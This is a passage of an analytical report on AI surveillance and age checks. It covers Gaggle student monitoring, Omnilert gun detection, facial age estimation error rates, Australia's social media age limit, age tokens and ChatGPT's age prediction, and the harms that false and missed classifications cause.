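The program Gaggle monitors about six million students in roughly 1,500 American school districts around the clock, whereas exam proctoring lasts a few hours. According to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, a machine-learning algorithm scans what students write or search for on school laptops, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. When it detects possible signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to reviewers at Gaggle. If they think the matter may be serious, they alert the school, by telephone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where no one answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

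Vendors rarely publish how often these alerts are wrong, but the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, tracked its own. Using records obtained by the Associated Press, Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Under Gaggle's procedure, its own reviewers see the material before the school does, so these false alarms remained after human review.

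A precision of about one-third is far better than that of California's exam flags, but it is harder to defend when false alarms do more than take up a counsellor's time, as some did in Lawrence. Gaggle flagged photography students for suspected nudity and deleted the pictures from their school accounts. According to the AI Incident Database, security guards took one student out of class for questioning over a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Students sued the district in 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance.

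In a single year, Gaggle issued alerts about roughly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, a tenth of the district's enrolment. Reporters asked the district for records of what set off the alerts and by mistake received links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which opened without a password. The documents covered depression, eating disorders and addiction, and at least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender. Gaggle had saved these screenshots only to support its alerts, so their release is a direct example of the hazard of later use. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It keeps the links open until then so that staff who receive an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly.

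Monitoring can do harm even when its alerts are correct. In Durham, North Carolina, a Gaggle alert about self-harm led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family, according to an advocate who spoke to the school board. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. A student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, says that school devices are not the place for unlimited self-exploration, and that a school will be held liable if a student makes a threat on one.

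The worst outcomes occur when an alert reaches the police. In August 2023 a 13-year-old in Tennessee, whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican, wrote in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that they couldn't speak to her until the next day and that officers strip-searched her. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Patterson says the school misused Gaggle and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". But a new Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. This left staff little room to treat an obvious joke as one, so even a reviewer who understood the context might not have prevented the arrest.

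### The evidence on suicide and violence

Schools that use these programs mostly defend them with individual cases. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver, who receives three or four alerts a month, told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling. In about half the cases, she said, the district contacts parents immediately. A middle-school student near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking asked for help by writing messages for the software to pick up. These accounts are credible and show that the software finds some children whom adults had missed.

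Cases in which children got help after an alert don't show how many deaths or attacks monitoring software prevents. Some of these children would have found help anyway, and a Vancouver counsellor says that students find workarounds once they know they are being flagged. A 2023 study by the research institute RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and as of March 2025 no independent research had shown that the software measurably lowers suicide rates or violence. School officials told reporters that they don't track measures of effectiveness. Because districts adopt these programs at different times, researchers could compare suicide attempts in districts that already have them with attempts in similar districts that don't.

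Hospital admissions are no substitute for such a study. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations of children for mental-health evaluation, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these interventions may have saved a life, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember them as traumatic rather than helpful.

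The lack of outcome data matters for the necessity test because hiring more counsellors is a clear and less intrusive alternative. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, argues that more alerts won't prevent suicides in a district with too few counsellors to respond to them. The counterargument is that one counsellor can't monitor what thousands of students write late at night. Without outcome data, neither side can show which option would protect more children.

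### Cameras that look for guns

Omnilert's software scans images from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in 2023 under a three-year, $2.6 million contract. When the software detects a possible gun, it alerts staff. Trained reviewers in the district's safety office either validate the alert, which brings in the police, or cancel it. The Banner, a local newspaper, reports that the software has sent thousands of alerts and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to Maryland's inspector general for education.

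Human review filters out most alerts, but the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining ones involved a real gun, so it doesn't give the system's precision. The district, the police and a county councilman have said that Omnilert helped prevent "bad outcomes" in some cases, without giving details or numbers. The system's sensitivity is also uncertain. ArcaMax reports that Omnilert's software failed to detect the gun used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. A wounded student has sued the company. According to Gadget Review's *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student*, the lawsuit alleges that Omnilert afterwards removed phrases such as "saves lives" from its marketing and added warnings about false alerts and limited visibility.

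On 20 October 2025, police officers handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School over a crisp packet. The police response is unusually well documented, and the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an object in the hand of Taki Allen, 16, who is sitting outside after football practice | A reviewer at Omnilert recognises that there is no gun |
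| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the county police check the alert and cancel it | The cancellation replaces the alert on every recipient's phone |
| 7:17 | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer | The principal reaches the safety office first |
| After 7:17 | The officer calls the local police station, because it is after school hours | The officer or the station checks whether the alert is still active |
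| 7:23 | Police arrive in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | They know that the report began with an AI alert that reviewers had cancelled |

The first row relies partly on a lawsuit. According to the plaintiffs' account, the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation*, Omnilert's own reviewers missed the error. The school and police reviewers recognized it within two minutes, so the response could have ended there. The inspector general found that the principal had received the alert as a text message, opened the video and enlarged the image. Doing this on a phone can make the cancellation text easy to overlook. The principal tried to contact safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police department, so someone there could probably have checked its status within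 minutes.

The best point to stop the response was therefore when the alert was cancelled. The district has promised annual training and reminders, which rely on people remembering a procedure while they fear a shooting. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format, and that the district review how many people receive alerts. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. The committee's proposal looks like the stronger safeguard, because it would work even if the principal made the same mistake again. In November 2025, after another Omnilert alert at Parkville High School in the same county, a police supervisor requested a search of the property while staff moved students to a safe area, according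 to the AI Incident Database.

The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias" against Allen, who is Black, because it analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because Respondus Monitor can flag dark-skinned students more often without data on their race. Ruling out bias requires comparing error rates between groups. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part and questions whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. Omnilert blamed the error on the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image, but the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

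Omnilert said after the incident that the process had "functioned as intended", since people had quickly verified the alert.

The statement, which the AI Incident Database records, fits the first two minutes but not the seventeen minutes that followed. Allen and three teammates sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that officers with drawn guns ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The students want the court to bar the county and its schools from using the software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

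The law professor Michele Gilman explains in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) that the students must prove a direct link between Omnilert's product and the harm to hold the company liable. Omnilert can point to the cancellation and everything people did after it. Gilman thinks these later mistakes "don't necessarily erase" the company's negligence, and that its accuracy claims don't seem to match real-world use. A ruling against Omnilert would give vendors a financial reason to measure and disclose their error rates.

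## Facial age estimation and identity checks for age-restricted services

Unlike a school, which knows which children it is monitoring, a website usually doesn't know who its visitors are. To keep children out, it has to check everyone, including adults entitled to be there. Since July 2025 the UK has required sites that allow pornography to do this, and since December 2025 Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts.

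Platforms can predict age from behaviour, as Discord and ChatGPT do, but they tend to ask for a face scan or an identity document when a prediction is doubtful. The European Commission's draft leaves face-based age estimation outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so in the EU the legal limits on it come mostly from data-protection law.

### How software estimates age from a face

The user takes a selfie or a short video, sometimes turning their head to show that a live person is there. The software finds the face in the image and passes it to a neural network trained on photographs of people of known age. The network estimates the user's age, such as 19.4, and the site compares the estimate with a threshold.

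The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of facial age estimation software. Its report *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, with results up to August 2025) distinguishes age estimation from face recognition, which compares two images to check whether they show the same person. Age estimation needs only one image and no name, and the company can delete the image once it has the estimate, though users can't check whether it does.

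The estimates also change with factors unrelated to age. NIST tested 33 algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000 in almost the same pose. The estimates changed by an average of one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. They also changed when one of the researchers talked, smiled or frowned in a one-minute video.

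### Average error and false passes

NIST's main measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. If the software estimates that two 16-year-olds are 14 and 20, the errors are two and four years, and the mean absolute error is three years. On one large set of visa photographs, the best algorithm's mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in NIST's 2014 study to 2.6 years in August 2025.

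The mean absolute error doesn't show how many children would get into an adult site. Of the two 16-year-olds, only the one estimated to be 20 could pass a threshold of 18. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also report the false-positive rate at each age. NIST treats passing as the positive result, so a false positive is a minor who gets in.

NIST's test photographs come from US visa applications, immigration offices, border posts and police mugshots, and many are only about 300 pixels wide. Educated Guesswork argues that they make the software look less accurate than it is with a modern phone camera. For 13- to 17-year-olds, NIST measured a mean absolute error of 2.67 years, while the British vendor Yoti reports 1.1 years for its own software on larger images. Independent tests in Australia came closer to Yoti's figure. But when NIST switched from immigration-office photographs to border webcam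 images, the share of girls aged 14 to 17 whom one Yoti algorithm estimated to be 25 or older rose from 5.6% to 19.7%. A child's selfie taken in a dark bedroom may be closer in quality to the webcam images.

### A challenge age of 25

For an age limit of 18, sites typically set the threshold at 25, called the challenge age. Anyone with a lower estimate has to prove their age another way, usually with a document. The table shows how many of 1,000 people of each age would pass the face check, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. It uses figures from Hanaoka and colleagues for an algorithm that Yoti submitted in July 2025.

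| True age | Pass at challenge age 25 | Pass at challenge age 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 17 | 5 |
| 16 | 39 | 11 |
| 17 | 67 | 19 |
| 18 | 87 | 24 |
| 19 | 159 | 47 |
| 20 | 242 | 73 |

With a challenge age of 25, 39 of the 1,000 children aged 16 get in. The site sends 913 of the 18-year-olds, 841 of the 19-year-olds and 758 of the 20-year-olds to a document check, although all of them are old enough. Raising the challenge age to 28 keeps out another 96 of the 4,000 minors in the table, but also sends 344 more of the 3,000 young adults to a document check, along with many people in their later twenties.

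Older adults mostly pass. Across all ages from 18 to 71, the algorithm sends about 9% of adults to a further check at a challenge age of 25, and about 15% at 28. But if 1,000 people of each age from 14 to 71 visited a site, a challenge age of 25 would stop about 3,900 minors and 5,000 adults. More than half of the people asked for a document would be adults, and the proportion would be higher on a site with fewer underage visitors.

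The choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the choice of threshold. At a challenge age of 25, the share of 16-year-olds who passed ranged from 0.8% for the best algorithm to 44% for the worst. NIST has kept testing new algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade-press report on the results of 15 May 2026, gives the lowest false-positive rate in the challenge-25 test as 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

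### Differences by sex and region of birth

An average can hide large differences between groups. Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds whom three of the algorithms estimated to be 25 or older.

| Group | Regula | Yoti | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls born in East Africa | 7% | 11% | 8% |
| Girls born in East Asia | 1.3% | 12% | 26% |
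| Girls born in Eastern Europe | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Boys born in East Africa | 0.3% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Boys born in East Asia | 0.2% | 2.0% | 37% |
| Boys born in Eastern Europe | 0% | 0.6% | 6% |

The samples are small, and some of these figures could be off by several points. Most algorithms let more girls through than boys, but Neurotechnology's let more boys through among children born in East Africa and East Asia. Because the bias differs between algorithms, a site has to look up the results for the one it uses before correcting for it.

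Overestimating a group's ages weakens protection for its children, while underestimating them makes access harder for its adults. On border photographs with a challenge age of 25, a Youverse algorithm accepted 99% of 30-year-old men born in East Africa but only 42% of 30-year-old women born in East Asia. Most of the women would have to show a document to use a site that nearly all of the men could enter with a selfie.

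Biometric Update reports that these gaps are narrowing in the newest algorithms. Vendors quote their best results, however. Biometric Update reported that in January 2026 Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, cited a mean absolute error of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30 on mugshots, which he considers the NIST images most like selfies. Yoti's previous algorithm had an error of 2.3 years for men and 3.1 for women on mugshots of people in the same age range.

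### What identity documents add

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and then their own face. Software reads the date of birth and uses face recognition to confirm that the document belongs to the user. The site or its contractor then has the user's exact age, but also their name, an image of their face and often their address.

Document checks wrongly reject different adults than facial age estimation does. Educated Guesswork notes that about 9% of American adults have no valid driving licence, and that some people can't show their faces for religious reasons or have facial differences that interfere with face matching. Using Yoti's figures for a challenge age of 20, the blog estimates that face estimation would wrongly reject 6.9% of adults on a site with Facebook's audience, compared with 11.3% for document checks. On Pornhub, whose users are younger,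 both methods would wrongly reject about 13.5% of adults. The estimates for document checks are probably too high, since some people without a licence have a passport.

A site can offer both a face scan and a document check, so that someone who fails the scan can still use a document. But a young adult may look under 20 and have no licence. If looking young and lacking a licence are unrelated, about a fifth of American 18-year-olds would fail both checks. Adding more methods would help these adults, but it would also help children get in, because a child only has to get past the weakest check.

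### Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia's rule, which took effect on 10 December 2025, prohibits platforms from letting under-16s have accounts. It doesn't penalise children or their parents, or stop anyone from watching videos without logging in. The country's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), has concentrated on ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A platform may not make government identity documents the only way to prove age, and it must destroy the data it collects for age checks after using that data.

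Before the rule started, the government sponsored a technology trial. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the March compliance report from the regulator eSafety, says the trial found that facial age estimation is popular and works well for people considerably older or younger than the age limit, but makes more mistakes near 16. The trial also found that some vendors were preparing to keep more personal data than they needed because they expected regulators to ask for it.

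Setting the challenge age well above the legal limit, the usual remedy for errors near the limit, works poorly when the limit is 16. In NIST's results for August 2025, the best algorithms needed a challenge age of 19 to pass fewer than 10% of 15-year-olds, and Yoti's needed 21. Better cameras would lower those figures somewhat. But a platform with a challenge age of 19 would send many 16- and 17-year-olds to a second check, and teenagers are less likely than adults to have an identity document. An Australian platform therefore has to let many under-16s through, exclude many people who are old enough, or rely on other evidence of age.

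The platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by early March. These figures don't measure how many children were affected, because many children have several accounts and some of the accounts were no longer in use.

Surveys give a better idea of how many children lost access. In January and February 2026, eSafety questioned 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds. Of these parents, 49.7% said their child had their own account before the rule, and 31.3% said their child had one afterwards. eSafety is also surveying children themselves in a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families. The study's first results, *Early days, early insights* (2026), compare answers from just before the rule with those from March and April. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes'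 *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), but 81.5% had still used one of the restricted platforms in the previous four weeks. The two surveys covered different ages, and some children may have accounts their parents don't know about.

The rule reduced children's self-reported account ownership by about a fifth in its first months. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

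The main reason so many children kept their accounts seems to be that platforms hadn't checked their age, rather than that face scans were inaccurate. Among parents whose child still had an account, 66.8% told eSafety that the platform hadn't yet asked the child to verify their age. In a commercial survey by Pureprofile six months after the rule began, only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, though close to half of those said they had passed as over 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). Errors would matter much more if platforms scanned every child without improving the checks.

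eSafety criticised several practices that the platforms could change quickly:

- At least one platform invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered it wrongly. Many 14- and 15-year-olds could then keep their accounts if a face scan overestimated their age.
- Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five.
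- Most platforms didn't check age at or near sign-up. Some blocked a child who entered an age under 16 for only a few hours, after which the child could try again with a different date of birth.
- Some platforms wouldn't act on a parent's report without proof of parenthood, such as a letter from a lawyer.

Repeated attempts undermine a face check because part of the error is random. If a 15-year-old had a 20% chance of passing each scan and the scans were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. Real scans are not independent, because a child who looks young will usually get a low estimate every time, but a child near the threshold may be able to pass by changing the lighting or pulling a face. eSafety therefore wants a platform that still doubts a user's age to move to a stronger method, such as a check through a bank, instead of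 just repeating the scan.

**Wrongful removals.** People aged 16 or over have complained to eSafety about losing accounts, but eSafety doesn't think the problem has been widespread on any platform. It bases that view on complaints and gives no error rate. People who get their accounts back on appeal, or open new ones, may never complain to a regulator. Wrongful removals may plausibly still have been rare, because the platforms have checked so few users. The platform that invited declared under-16s to take a face scan said it did so to avoid removing people who had entered the wrong age, but this reduced wrongful removals at the expense of letting more children through.

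In March 2026 eSafety moved from monitoring to enforcement and was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It aimed to make enforcement decisions in at least some of these cases by mid-year. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but eSafety must prove that a platform lacked reasonable systems, not just that some children still have accounts. EconoTimes reports that legal challenges to the rule itself were due to be heard in November.

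### Whether the rule protects children

Child-safety advocates don't expect an age limit to stop every child. Asking users for their date of birth stops almost no one, and parents find it harder to say no to social media when every other child in the class is on it. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government compares its social media age limit to a minimum drinking age. Some teenagers drink anyway, but few people think shops should therefore sell them alcohol. On this view, platforms are to blame for the low compliance. SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches* quotes a minister who accused some of them of "taking the mickey" with lax checks.

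Critics put more weight on the results. In *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*, Howell (2026) finds the early progress remarkably modest and notes that other governments are considering the same policy. Evidence on harm is also limited so far. In January and February 2026, eSafety saw no notable change from the same months in 2025 in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts. Teachers reported that some students seemed relieved to be off social media, while others celebrated getting around the rule. They hadn't seen the harm to vulnerable children that some people had feared over the summer holidays.

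Two months of complaints can't show whether the rule works, because most children with accounts had kept them and the number of complaints also depends on how willing children are to report abuse. eSafety has tried to keep children willing to report by promising not to tell platforms that a child who complains has an account. The two-year study will be more informative, especially if it can compare children who lost their accounts with similar children who kept them.

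Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the effect of these checks on adults. An adult who wants to read about sexuality, addiction or politics may not want to show a face or a passport first, and someone with no suitable document may lose access. The comparison with drinking-age checks supports both sides. A shop assistant usually asks for ID only from people who look young, and a challenge age works in roughly the same way. But a website receives a copy of the document, while the shop assistant only glances at it and hands it back.

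### The UK's rules for comparison

The UK's Online Safety Act sets an age limit of 18 for pornography and some other harmful content. The regulator, Ofcom, requires "highly effective" age assurance, so that "children are not normally able to encounter pornographic content", as quoted by Educated Guesswork. This limit suits facial age estimation better than Australia's limit of 16, because a site doesn't have to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. It can use a challenge age of 25, since most of the adults it stops can prove their age with a document, a credit card or a bank account.

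Ofcom hasn't set a maximum error rate, but New York's attorney general has proposed letting no more than 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds pass as adults. With a challenge age of 25, Yoti's algorithm would on average meet all three limits, even on NIST's photographs. Numerical limits are much easier to test than a requirement that checks be "effective". They also let a site with accurate enough software lower its challenge age and so stop fewer adults.

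They don't cover evasion. When the British rules took effect, virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, quickly climbed the app-store charts. New York also proposed that a check should detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it. Educated Guesswork doubts that such a figure means much, because the detection rate depends on which tricks people try, and a site can hardly detect an adult who takes the check for a child.

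### The Discord breach

In October 2025 Discord disclosed that an attacker had accessed data held by an outside company that handled its customer support. Discord said the attacker may have obtained photographs of passports or driving licences that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal against decisions about their age.

The breach shows how a wrong age estimate can put a person's identity documents at risk. Many of the people appealing were presumably adults whom Discord had wrongly judged too young. To correct the mistake, they had to hand over far more sensitive data than a face scan needs, and the attacker could then reach it. Nobody can change their date of birth after a theft, and a photograph of a passport can help a thief impersonate its owner.

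A site that raises its challenge age to keep out more children also collects more passports and so puts more of them at risk, unless it offers another kind of check. In the example with Yoti's algorithm, a site with a limit of 18 would ask 913 out of 1,000 18-year-olds for further proof. The safest way to handle an appeal is to record the outcome and delete the image immediately. This has to include every copy held by a contractor or in a support inbox, because a promise to delete face scans doesn't cover a passport attached to a support ticket.

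### The European Data Protection Board's position

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also states that platforms are not obliged to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. This left it unclear how far platforms could go if they chose to check ages anyway.

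The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) in September 2026. The EDPB accepts that Article 28 of the DSA can provide a legal basis for processing personal data to protect minors, as long as the processing is necessary and proportionate, which the platform must demonstrate.

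The EDPB then says that platforms should avoid age checks that could unambiguously identify a user, and should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of Article 28 alone. The first limit counts heavily against uploading a passport to the platform itself, since a passport is designed to identify its holder. A face estimate is easier to defend if the platform deletes the image and never matches it to a name.

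The word "alone" means that another law might still justify keeping the data. The limit also concerns permanent storage, so a platform could arguably keep the result of a check for a limited time. A platform that deletes the result has to check the same person again, and each new check is another intrusion and another chance of error. The position doesn't require platforms to stop checking ages. The EDPB calls the safety of minors online a major and growing concern, which platforms must balance against the privacy of all their users.

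### Tokens that prove only "over 18"

A site doesn't need to know who a visitor is or when they were born. It only needs to know whether they are old enough, and an age token can prove that without revealing anything else about them. It works like this:

1. A trusted issuer, such as a government agency or a bank, checks the user's age once.
2. The issuer puts a digitally signed statement on the user's phone that the holder is over 18, with no name or date of birth.
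3. When a site asks for proof of age, the phone presents the statement.
4. The site verifies the signature, which shows that the statement is genuine, and lets the user in.

The site never receives the passport, and the issuer doesn't need to know which site the user visits. The European Commission published a design for such an app in July 2025, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first countries to pilot it. Member states can adapt the design or build it into the digital identity wallets that EU law requires them to offer.

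Tokens fit the EDPB's first limit well only if the design also prevents tracking. If a phone presents the same signed statement everywhere, sites can compare records and recognise the same visitor, and an issuer that kept a copy could identify the visitor. Giving each phone a batch of single-use statements stops sites from linking visits, but an issuer that records the statements could still identify a user with a site's help. With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid statement without showing it, so the site and the issuer have no statement to match. The site can still see the visitor's internet address and any account they log in to.

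Privacy also makes tokens easier to share undetected. An 18-year-old could let a younger brother use their phone, or run a service that answers age requests for strangers. If separate uses of a token can't be linked, it is hard to notice that one adult's token has been used on a thousand sites in an hour. The app can require a fingerprint or PIN each time and limit the number of proofs per day. These measures would hinder large-scale resale, but they wouldn't stop an adult from unlocking the app for a younger sibling.

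Tokens also don't remove the need for documents, because the issuer still has to check a passport or a bank record once. A breach at the issuer could be serious, although one careful issuer is probably safer than dozens of websites and their contractors. People without a suitable document or a smartphone need another way to prove their age. This problem is worse for an age limit of 16, because many of the teenagers who would need a token don't have a suitable document. Schools or parents could vouch for them, but the token would then be only as reliable as the person who vouched.

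Many child-safety advocates welcome tokens because they answer the complaint that effective checks must compromise adults' privacy. Some privacy groups worry that once proving one's age takes a single tap, governments will require it on many more sites, and perhaps ask for nationality or a real name next. The mathematics behind the tokens can't prevent this, since the same wallet that proves "over 18" can hold other facts about its owner, and only the law can limit which facts a site may ask for.

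## ChatGPT's prediction of which users are under 18

OpenAI asks new ChatGPT users how old they are, but a 13-year-old can easily claim to be 19, so on 20 January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use the chatbot. Like Discord's age prediction, the system profiles everyone so that most adults don't need a face or document check.

### Signals and the default

A machine-learning model combines several signals to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) names four: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. By November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the model gives each signal.

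The stated age is only one signal, so an adult who gave their true date of birth can still be classed as a minor. OpenAI also updates its predictions, and a new one can move someone out of the adult version. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

OpenAI applies the teen setting when the system is unsure or lacks information. This resembles the challenge age of 25 on a pornography site, because both misclassify more adults to miss fewer minors. But the site blocks a visitor whose age is in doubt until they prove it, while ChatGPT remains available with restrictions.

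At first the teen setting mainly filtered content, reducing exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a fuller version that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The chatbot should now also avoid romantic language and not imply that it has feelings. It reminds users to take breaks and steers those who want quick homework answers towards a tutoring mode. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some emergencies.

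How much an adult loses in this setting depends on what they use ChatGPT for. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), writes that the chatbot should help an adult with a story that depicts a suicide but should refuse a teenager. A novelist whom the system mistakes for a 16-year-old would lose that help, while someone who only writes spreadsheet formulas might barely notice the change.

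In January OpenAI said that age prediction would reach the EU "in the coming weeks". It doesn't seem to have announced a start date since, but the help page now has a special rule for Italy, so the system presumably runs in at least one member state. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout of the new teen version was due to finish within two weeks of its launch.

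### Correcting a wrong prediction

An adult can leave the teen setting by proving their age to Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. In Italy it may ask for both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days of verification and that OpenAI never receives them.

OpenAI receives the user's date of birth or an estimate of their age, and stores it. Deleting the passport photo after a week doesn't delete this information. When age prediction launched, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that Persona passed back only a yes or no. Either the arrangement has changed or that description was incomplete.

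The seven-day limit is still useful because quick deletion leaves far fewer documents to steal in a breach like Discord's, but it doesn't protect a document during the week Persona holds it.

After a successful age check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. A user who objects to being profiled can therefore end the profiling by showing their face or a document to another company. They can also object by email, though OpenAI doesn't say what happens then. Adults whom a new prediction has moved into the teen version can verify their age at any time, but others can do so only if their account offers the option.

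The burden of proving age probably falls most heavily on the youngest adults. A first-year university student asks about coursework, keeps student hours and may have a fairly new account, so their age is likely to be the hardest to predict. Facial age estimation is also least reliable close to the age limit. An 18-year-old could easily fail both the behavioural test and the selfie check, and then have to show a passport to do something a 40-year-old can do without any check.

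Most adults wrongly flagged as under 18 can refuse to verify their age and stay in the teen setting, so the error is much less harmful than a false flag in a bar exam or a school threat alert. But some users may receive a separate notice requiring them to verify by a deadline.

### Minors whom the system misses

The only reported error rate for ChatGPT's age prediction comes from the press. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, The Wall Street Journal found that the system had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the system would have misclassified about 12 million minors as adults.

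The figure came up because OpenAI planned to let verified adults generate erotica. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. A 14-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult now gets the ordinary adult ChatGPT. This is less serious than access to erotica, but the adult version lacks the protections OpenAI considers necessary for that age.

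It also isn't clear which minors the 12% refers to. OpenAI places teenagers who give their real age in the teen setting anyway, so prediction matters for those who give a false one. Suppose that 80 out of 100 teenagers tell the truth and the system misses 12 of the other 20. The error rate is 12% of all teenagers but 60% of those whom only the prediction could have caught. (The 80 is an invented figure.)

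Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on children's media, tested this case in autumn 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* describes how testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned locker combinations, summer camps, the start of puberty and needing rides from their parents. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teen version.

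Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that when the testers eventually wrote that they were 13, the chatbot replied with remarks about how people develop "at 13", but the accounts stayed classed as adult. The model that writes the answers and the one that predicts age evidently don't share all their information. A parent who sees a reply suited to a 13-year-old could reasonably assume that the teen protections are on.

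If the system missed 12% of minors at random, it would miss three in a row less than 0.2% of the time. The 12% rate therefore probably doesn't describe teenagers who register as adults, at least not within a week. But the test covered only seven days, which may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time, and all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The testers also averaged more than 140 prompts a day, whereas OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Such heavy use gave the system more evidence than usual, but it may also have looked unlike a teenager's.

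OpenAI disputes Common Sense Media's wider findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's objection that much of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active. That could explain missing alerts to parents, but it doesn't obviously affect the results for accounts registered to adults. According to ABC News, Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which gives the group no financial reason to be harsh.

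### Adults in the teen setting

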